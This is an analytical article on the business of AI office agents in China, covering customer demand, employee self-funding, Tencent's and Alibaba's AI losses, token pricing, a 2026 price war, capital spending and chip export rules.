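Chinese spending on programming tools is small. 雷峰网's *大厂AI To B大战，这回战场为什么是办公？* cites an IDC figure of 399 million yuan for the Chinese market in 2025, and a forecast of 1.17 billion for 2026. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion worldwide within a year of its launch, more than 40 times the Chinese market's 2025 total. Agents have proved themselves most clearly in programming, so weak spending there suggests that Chinese companies may also be reluctant to pay for office agents,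 although the forecast growth is more encouraging.

The most encouraging account comes from Liu Ming, a Feishu reseller, who told 雷峰网 that the business has moved from selling seats to selling packs of AI use. A customer may buy a pack for 99,000 yuan, use it up quickly and have to buy another. Companies complain about the expense but hesitate to limit employees' use, because employees notice at once when the agent stops working. Liu says 90% of all Feishu customers, new and existing, bought AI products in the latest quarter. A reseller has an incentive to sound optimistic, but repeat purchases are better evidence of demand than a first order.

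Some large companies have also agreed to be named as customers. ByteDance's customers for Doubao Work include the airline Air China and the state-owned conglomerate China Resources. Changan appears in Tencent's advertisements for WorkBuddy and also uses QwenWork. One of its managers, Jing Xiaofei, told Yicai Global that agents make certain tasks several times or even tens of times more efficient. But he said Changan still wants to analyse its spending more systematically to make sure the benefits exceed the cost.

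If an agent saves each of 100 employees four hours a month, the company gains 400 hours, but it benefits financially only if it employs fewer people or they get more done. Employees also spend some of the saved time checking the results. 非凡产研's *打工人自述Work Agent真实体验，工作交给了AI为什么还要忙半天？* (2026), a survey of more than 500 users, found that their three main complaints about office agents were the price, the slowness and the tiring work of checking. In DoNews's test of four agents on drinks-shop records, QwenWork reported that one brand had 700 shops in shopping centres when it had 83. An employee who knew the brand would spot that error, but might then feel obliged to check every other number in the report.

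Most of the reported productivity gains, such as IM Motors' shorter meeting preparation, are customers' own figures, and none of the three suppliers has published a renewal rate for its office agent. Until they do, the repeat purchases Liu describes are about the closest thing to evidence that companies find agents worth the money.

Rising bills could discourage Chinese companies from paying for AI. More than 60% of leading Chinese companies have begun to use generative AI in core work such as research and customer service, according to IDC, and over 30% of those say they can't control what it costs. These companies already pay for AI, but they may soon ration it. The problem isn't limited to China. In a KPMG survey of 2,145 executives in 20 countries and regions, 29% did not know why their AI costs were rising, as IT之家's *毕马威调查：AI按量计费模式吓退企业高管，近1/3承认不懂经济账* (2026) reports.

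### Employees who pay for themselves

Some employees buy AI for work with their own money. 钛媒体 describes office workers who subscribe to three or four services, and at least one whose monthly AI bill is as high as the rent. In March 2026, large technology companies began ranking staff by how many tokens they used. A Tencent employee wrote online that the company gave each person AI worth about 220,000 yuan a year. By June, there were reports online that Tencent had replaced equal allowances with amounts that depended on the task. If the reports are right, Tencent found its employees' use too expensive, even though it sells tokens itself. Programmers used to working with AI then started buying their own tokens.

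Other employers never paid. A July commentary on 钛媒体 accuses companies of including AI use in performance reviews while refusing to reimburse it, which leaves employees to pay for the company's experiments. Their spending shows that they find the tools useful, but it also gives their employers a reason not to buy. An employer might reconsider when it realises that staff are putting its documents into personal accounts.

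Individuals are unlikely to make up for companies that don't pay. In October 2026, the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) published a survey with 4,747 valid answers. Only 2.1% had never used AI tools at work, but 44.2% had never paid for AI software. Asked about AI for office work, they answered:

| Attitude to paying | Share |
|---|---|
| Willing to pay themselves | 17.7% |
| Willing to pay only small sums | 34.7% |
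| Only if the employer pays | 24.9% |
| The free functions are enough | 17.2% |

Just over half of the respondents would pay something, but only 8% would spend 1,000 yuan or more a year on AI products of any kind, and a WorkBuddy business seat costs 2,376 yuan at list price. The magazine ran the survey with a cartoon brand, so the respondents were probably younger and keener on technology than most office workers. 后浪研究所's *1008个年轻人的AI生存实录* (2026), a survey of 1,008 young people, found that AI had cost them money and left them with more work, which gives them little reason to spend more.

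### Whether owning the workplace app wins paying customers

Adding an agent to an app that people already use is an easy way to introduce it. QwenWork had more than 30 million registered users a month after its launch, partly because people could open it from inside DingTalk and got free credits for registering. 王雪然 argues that this number shows DingTalk's reach rather than demand for the agent. Alibaba did not publish figures for payment or daily use alongside the registration number.

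DingTalk's history gives little reason to expect that many of these users will pay. Alibaba tried to sell its cloud services and DingTalk together in 2020, but according to 丁, the two businesses did little more than refer customers to each other. The technology was less capable then, and an agent lets the two businesses do much more for each other. Even so, access to 26 million organisations has never been enough to get most of them to pay.

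Feishu has done better, but its paying customers have already decided that office software is worth money, have a contract with ByteDance and know its sales staff. Selling them an AI pack is far easier than persuading a company that has used DingTalk free for ten years to pay for anything. The high share of Feishu customers who buy AI may therefore be due more to who they are than to how well the agent and the app work together.

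WorkBuddy had 21 million visits in June 2026, before Tencent had fully connected it to WeCom. That was slightly more than ByteDance's TRAE and Alibaba's QoderWork combined. Lu Feng, an analyst quoted by 雷峰网, thinks most people would pick WorkBuddy if they could choose for themselves, but expects a different result when the employer decides. If a DingTalk salesperson agrees an annual contract with a company's owner, the whole staff has to use QwenWork, even if they prefer WorkBuddy.

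So owning the office app seems to help most with companies that already pay for it, and with business owners who want one supplier for everything. It doesn't keep competitors out, since the carmaker bought all three agents and Changan uses at least two. DingTalk's 190,000 paying organisations are the customers most like Feishu's, so Alibaba could settle part of the question by publishing how many of them have also bought QwenWork.

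## Does the revenue cover the cost?

AI still costs Tencent and Alibaba more than it brings in. In the September quarter of 2026, AI reduced Tencent's operating profit by about 15 billion yuan. Alibaba's cloud and AI businesses together lost less than two billion yuan, because cloud profits offset part of the AI losses. ByteDance doesn't publish accounts, so its results are only partly known.

### Tencent's AI products

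Tencent reported adjusted operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan for the quarter, 6% less than a year earlier. Without "new AI products", it would have been 83.3 billion, a rise of 8%, so these products cost 15.2 billion more than they earned. They are mainly the Hy models, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, the programming tool CodeBuddy, and Xiaowei, the assistant inside WeChat.

Tencent's growth rates make it possible to estimate the cost in earlier quarters:

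| Quarter ending | Adjusted operating profit (billion yuan) | Without new AI products | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 72.6 | About 77 | About 4.5 |
| March 2026 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 8.8 |
| June 2026 | 75.6 | About 86 | About 10 |
| September 2026 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 |

The net cost has more than tripled in a year, although the group of products has changed a little because Xiaowei only began testing in June. The cost now equals 18% of the profit that the rest of Tencent makes, up from 10% in the March quarter.

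Tencent does not report WorkBuddy's results separately. WorkBuddy's sales in the quarter were below 840 million yuan, so they offset only a small part of the group's costs. Much of the remaining cost probably comes from developing models. Tencent's research and development spending rose by roughly 9.6 billion yuan in a year, to 32.4 billion, while the net cost of the new AI products rose by 10 to 11 billion. Some of that research serves WeChat, games and advertising, but the two increases are close enough to suggest that Tencent spends more on developing AI than on running it for office workers.

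Even Tencent's accountants would have trouble calculating WorkBuddy's exact profit or loss, because it shares the Hy models with other Tencent products. WorkBuddy might come close to breaking even if Tencent counted only the cost of the computing its users need, but it would almost certainly make a large loss if Tencent also counted a third of the cost of developing Hy.

### Alibaba's cloud and its AI laboratories

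Alibaba's overall profit is a poor guide to how its AI business is doing, because subsidies for fast delivery and changes in the value of its shareholdings can each outweigh any change in its AI results. Net profit tripled to 64.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, but interest and investment gains came to 73.3 billion. In the March quarter, Alibaba had an operating loss of 848 million yuan, compared with a profit of 28.5 billion a year earlier.

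Alibaba reports its cloud and AI businesses in two segments. The cloud segment made 8.8 billion yuan of adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's main measure of operating profit, up 121% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). The other segment, AI Labs and Applications, lost 10.5 billion yuan, as 饶 reports.

| Quarter ending | Cloud (billion yuan) | AI Labs and Applications | Together |
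|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4.0 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| June 2026 | 5.8 | −13.9 | −8.1 |
| September 2026 | 8.8 | −10.5 | −1.7 |

The laboratories and applications spent about 3.40 yuan for every yuan they took in, down from more than five in the June quarter but up from a little over two a year earlier. Lower costs accounted for about two thirds of the improvement since June, and higher sales for the rest.

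Alibaba says the loss grew from a year ago because it invested more in AI and inference for the Qwen app cost more. Most people use that app for free, so much of the loss may not come from serving businesses. Alibaba reports QwenWork in the same segment as the app, so outsiders can't tell how much QwenWork loses. In October, Alibaba also launched Qwen Go!, a personal agent that runs in the cloud and will need more computing.

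If the laboratories' loss stays the same, the cloud business needs to earn only another 1.7 billion yuan a quarter to cover it. It added 3 billion yuan between June and September. But Alibaba spent more than 5 billion yuan on Lunar New Year vouchers in 2026, and a second campaign of that size would cancel out the gain.

### What is known about ByteDance

As 丁 reported, Feishu still loses money, but the size of the loss is unknown. Faster growth won't necessarily reduce the loss, because customers who use up an AI pack quickly also use a lot of computing.

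ByteDance's most profitable AI product may be the video generator Seedance. 高 and 陈 put its gross margin at 70% in their LatePost article. On sales of one billion yuan a month, that would leave 700 million after the direct costs of making the videos. That would just about cover the running costs of the free Doubao chatbot if they are 20 million yuan a day, the low end of their estimate, but less than half of them at 50 million a day. Neither calculation includes the cost of training models.

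ByteDance can afford to lose money on AI for years. It plans to invest more than 200 billion yuan in AI in 2026, about 60% of Sacra's estimate of its 2025 net profit. But this only shows that advertising and shopping can pay for AI, not whether AI revenue covers the cost.

### Does the profit come from renting out computing power?

Alibaba's accounts suggest that it makes money renting out computing power and loses money on AI applications, but two features of the accounts could make this misleading.

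The cloud sells to the rest of Alibaba as well as to outside customers. If the Qwen app pays the cloud for inference, the payment counts as revenue for the cloud and as a cost for AI Labs and Applications, so part of the cloud's profit could be the other segment's loss. But internal sales can't explain all of the profit. Outside customers probably supplied about 48 billion of the cloud's 61 billion yuan of revenue. If sales to them are as profitable as sales within Alibaba, they gave the cloud about seven billion yuan of profit.

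AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, less than half of Alibaba's cloud revenue. The rest came from ordinary servers, storage, databases and other services. Alibaba's management says AI products have higher gross margins but does not publish their profit. Cloud revenue grew by 12.5 billion yuan between the June and September quarters, and AI products accounted for 5.5 billion of that. Agents also use ordinary servers, so some of the remaining growth may have come from AI indirectly.

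Tencent's accounts are less detailed but suggest the same conclusion. Cloud revenue grew by 35% in a year, partly because of WorkBuddy. Tencent reports its cloud business in the same segment as payments and loans. That segment's revenue rose by about 3.6 billion yuan between the June and September quarters, but its gross profit hardly changed, so its gross margin fell from 52% to 50%. WorkBuddy's revenue grew more than fivefold in the September quarter with no visible effect on the segment's gross profit, though lower margins in payments could be hiding some improvement.

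AI seems to help Tencent most in advertising, where it chooses which advertisements people see. Advertising revenue rose 19% from a year earlier to 43 billion yuan, and gross profit rose by two billion, more than twice WorkBuddy's sales in the quarter. Better targeting was only one reason for the growth, and higher AI costs helped lower the gross margin from 57% to 52%. But advertisers already pay Tencent, so it doesn't have to persuade them to buy a new product.

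None of the three companies has shown a profit from AI office software. Alibaba has shown a profit from its cloud business, where a growing share of revenue comes from AI. This fits what the salespeople told LatePost, which is that they would all rather sell computing power or model access than software seats.

### What WorkBuddy earns per million tokens

WorkBuddy is the only one of the three office agents for which both revenue and token use are known. 降噪NoNoise puts its revenue at about $1.37 million a day, and its users consume more than 100 trillion tokens. That works out to revenue of about 1.37 US cents, or 0.09 yuan, per million tokens.

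WorkBuddy's average per million tokens is very low. The QwenWork plan that Alibaba sold on Li Jiaqi's livestream normally costs 28 yuan and came with about 20 million tokens, or 1.40 yuan per million, which is 15 times WorkBuddy's average. In September 2025, DeepSeek, known for its low prices, charged programmers 2 yuan per million tokens of new input, 0.20 yuan for cached input and 3 yuan for output. WorkBuddy's average is less than half the lowest of these prices.

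One reason is that many WorkBuddy users pay nothing. If nine out of ten tokens are free, the paid ones bring in about 0.90 yuan per million, much closer to an ordinary price.

Cached input also lowers the average. An agent resends the same text at every step, so the supplier can store its calculations for that text and reuse them, which takes far less computing than starting again. DeepSeek therefore charged a tenth as much for cached input as for new input. Suppose 90% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 8% are new input and 2% are output. At DeepSeek's 2025 prices, a million of these tokens would cost 0.40 yuan. Tencent would take in WorkBuddy's 0.09 yuan per million tokens at those prices if users paid for a little under a quarter of their tokens.

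The third reason is cheap models. Hy4 flash costs a twentieth as much as Hy4. If users who had used only Hy4 moved 90% of their tokens to flash, their average price per token would fall by more than 85%. WorkBuddy's users may well pay for more than a quarter of their tokens, but at lower prices than DeepSeek's.

A low average price can still be profitable if serving the tokens costs even less. Tencent doesn't publish that cost, but the effect of different costs is easy to calculate. The table assumes revenue of 9.2 million yuan a day and 100 trillion tokens:

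| Cost of serving a million tokens (yuan) | Daily cost (million yuan) | Result over a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | Profit of about 0.4 billion yuan |
| 0.09 | 9 | About break-even |
| 0.20 | 20 | Loss of about 1 billion yuan |
| 0.50 | 50 | Loss of about 3.8 billion yuan |

These results exclude advertising, salaries and the cost of developing models. They also count all revenue as Tencent's, although Tencent has to share some with other model makers. So WorkBuddy as a whole probably loses money unless its tokens are extremely cheap to serve. But even if serving them costs 0.50 yuan per million tokens, the loss would be only a quarter of the 15.2 billion yuan that Tencent's new AI products cost it in the September quarter.

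Tencent could raise the average by giving away less, as it did when it ended WorkBuddy's temporary free offer in November, or by persuading more people to use Hy4. It could also leave prices alone and make each token cheaper to serve, which is the purpose of flash.

### The price war of summer 2026

In August, Semafor warned that cheap new models from Alibaba and DeepSeek threatened margins. A price cut reduces profit by more than it reduces the price because the cost of serving each token stays the same. Suppose a company sells a million tokens for one yuan and spends 0.60 yuan on serving them:

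| Price (yuan) | Cost (yuan) | Gross profit | Gross margin | Sales needed for the same total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | As before |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | Twice as many tokens |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 14% | Four times as many |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | No amount is enough |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% | Twice as many |

A 20% price cut halves the profit on each token, so the company has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. A 40% cut leaves no profit on each token, so extra sales don't help. In the last row, the price halves and a more efficient model halves the cost too. The margin stays at 40%, but the company still has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same profit.

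Agents make such growth possible. ByteDance's models handled more than three times as many tokens a day in June 2026 as in December 2025, although not all of those were for paying customers. A company with idle servers gains most from extra use, because it has already bought the machines and mainly pays for more electricity. A company whose servers are full has to buy more or turn customers away.

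Servers were scarce in the autumn. Alibaba couldn't meet demand, and a November headline on 东方财富网 reported that DeepSeek was limiting use because computing power was short. A company already turning customers away has little to gain from cutting prices. The shortage probably limited the damage from the price war more than customer loyalty did.

Alibaba's cloud margin rose from 12% in the June quarter to 14.5% in the September quarter, during and just after the price war. This margin excludes the cost of developing the Qwen models, so it would not reflect all the harm from the price war. But the loss in AI Labs and Applications also shrank over the same period.

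Alibaba is also keeping its best model closed. It published the parameters of Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship in August, but not those of the newer Qwen4-Max, EconoTimes reports. Other companies therefore can't host Qwen4-Max and sell it for less, which partly answers García-Herrero's argument that makers of open-weight models have no power over prices. But customers can still choose a cheap open-weight model from another company, so Alibaba can charge more for Qwen4-Max only if it is clearly better.

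### Capital expenditure and cash

A company pays for a server up front but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates profit. Spending on AI servers therefore reduces cash flow sooner than it reduces profit.

| Billion yuan | September quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's capital expenditure | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Tencent's net cash at the end of the quarter | 102.4 | 58.2 | −13.7 |
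| Alibaba's capital expenditure | 31.5 | 67.8 | 50.5 |
| Alibaba's free cash flow | −21.8 | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Tencent has changed the most. For years it spent less on AI than its rivals, and 降噪NoNoise recalls a joke that it hoarded the fewest chips and made the most money. Its capital expenditure in the September quarter exceeded the 55.4 billion yuan analysts had expected. It was more than six times the amount a year earlier, and rose from 7% of revenue to 39%.

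Most of this spending has yet to reduce Tencent's profit. If all 81.4 billion yuan went on servers that last five years, it would add about four billion yuan a quarter to Tencent's costs, almost five times WorkBuddy's quarterly revenue at its November rate. Some of the money went on buildings and other assets that last longer, so the actual quarterly cost will be lower. Depreciation of property and equipment has already risen from 7.3 billion yuan to 12 billion in a year, and it will keep rising in 2027 even if Tencent stops buying.

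Free cash flow is roughly the money left after a company has run its business and paid for long-lived assets. Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the September quarter. A year earlier it was plus 58.5 billion, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Without about 86 billion yuan in advance payments for computing power, the minus 69.1 billion would have been plus 16.9 billion. Tencent won't have to pay that money again when the equipment arrives, so one quarter overstates the outflow over time. But leaving out the advance payments greatly understates what AI costs.

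In March, Tencent told investors that its "cash-generative core businesses" were paying for its growing investment in AI. By the end of September, it owed more than it held in cash and similar assets. The difference is small for a company that makes 68 billion yuan of operating profit a quarter, but a year ago Tencent held more than it owed.

Alibaba's capital expenditure in the September quarter was lower than in the June quarter but 60% higher than a year earlier. Its reasons include new capacity, higher prices for chip components, the need for ordinary processors to run agents, and the timing of purchases (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). Because components cost more, Alibaba's computing capacity grew by less than its spending. Higher component prices also make it harder to recover the cost of a server within three years, unless Alibaba can charge customers more.

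Alibaba's business brought in 15.7 billion yuan of cash in the quarter, helped by customers' advance payments and smaller losses on fast delivery. That was less than a third of its capital expenditure. Its free cash outflow over two quarters was 79 billion yuan. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), and raised another HK$80 billion in August. At an outflow of 40 billion yuan a quarter, the June sum alone would last about three years, before counting Alibaba's debts.

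Most of Alibaba's profit comes from its e-commerce segment, which made 38.9 billion yuan of adjusted EBITA in the quarter, more than four times as much as the cloud. Much of the improvement on a year earlier came from smaller delivery losses, while income from merchants hardly grew. Another delivery price war would leave Alibaba with less money for data centres.

### The American chip rule and Alibaba's plans

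Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced AI chips that they could not import by using data centres abroad. The American rule of November 2026 made this harder.

Alibaba may cut its 20-gigawatt data center target for 2032 and spend somewhat less, but Wu said it would invest more actively in Chinese computing power and its supply chain, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He still expects Alibaba's heaviest period of sustained investment to be 2027 and the first half of 2028, as more T-Head chips become available.

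Alibaba expects most of the AI computing power it adds after 2027 to use its own T-Head chips, and it plans to invest heavily in expanding their production, Caixin reports. Making its own chips saves Alibaba the profit that a company like Nvidia adds to the price, but Alibaba has to pay for the design and bears the loss if a generation arrives late or performs badly. The cost of a finished job matters most to customers, so a cheap chip that takes twice as long may save them nothing.

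The broker China Merchants Securities International expects modest damage. It cut its forecasts of Alibaba's revenue by 3% to 6% and of adjusted net profit by 6% to 8% for the three financial years to March 2029, according to 金融界's *招商证券国际：续将阿里巴巴-W(09988)列为中国互联网行业首选股* (2026). Profit forecasts usually fall by a larger percentage than revenue forecasts when a company with large fixed costs grows more slowly. The broker still ranks Alibaba first among Chinese internet shares because it believes T-Head can make up for much of the missing supply.

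Tencent has no chip business like T-Head. Lau told analysts that advanced AI chips were hard to get, so Tencent was using Chinese chips for some inference and buying from more local suppliers, 东方财富网 reports. Tencent may have made the 86 billion yuan of advance payments to secure supply while it could, in which case a large part of the outflow won't recur.

The rule could help Alibaba's margin while hurting its growth, because customers compete for the remaining computing power. But high prices make agents more expensive to run, and many large companies already struggle to control their AI spending.

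### Will 2028 bring relief?

Both managements expect their finances to improve in 2028. Wu predicts that Alibaba's cash flow will turn positive in the second half of that year. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* reports that Xu, his finance chief, promises to reach positive cash flow as early as possible and to pay attention to the return on capital.

Alibaba's cash flow could turn positive without AI becoming profitable. If Wu's timetable holds, its heaviest investment will have ended by mid-2028, and buying fewer servers will leave it with more cash. The combined profit of its cloud business and laboratories would be a better test, because it includes depreciation on servers Alibaba has already paid for.

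Lau compares Tencent's spending to building a factory, which can keep training models and producing tokens once it is built. He expects computing equipment to stay expensive in 2026 and 2027 and become much cheaper by 2028. He also expects training and inference to keep becoming several times more efficient, so the same machines will produce more tokens.

Producing more tokens raises revenue only if prices fall more slowly than output rises. If Tencent's machines produce four times as many tokens and the price halves, revenue doubles, as long as customers buy them all. If the price falls to a quarter, Tencent earns no more than before. Its competitors will get most of the same improvements, and much of the savings may go to customers, as it did in the summer.

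Cheaper equipment would also reduce the value of what the companies are buying now. A server that costs three million yuan, starts work at the beginning of 2027 and earns one million a year after running costs would pay for itself by the end of 2029. But if a rival could buy the same computing power for much less in 2028 and charge lower rents, the older server's owner would have to match them. If that cut the server's yearly earnings by 30% from the start of 2028, it would take almost four years to pay for itself. Over five years, it would earn only 800,000 yuan more than it cost, instead of two million.
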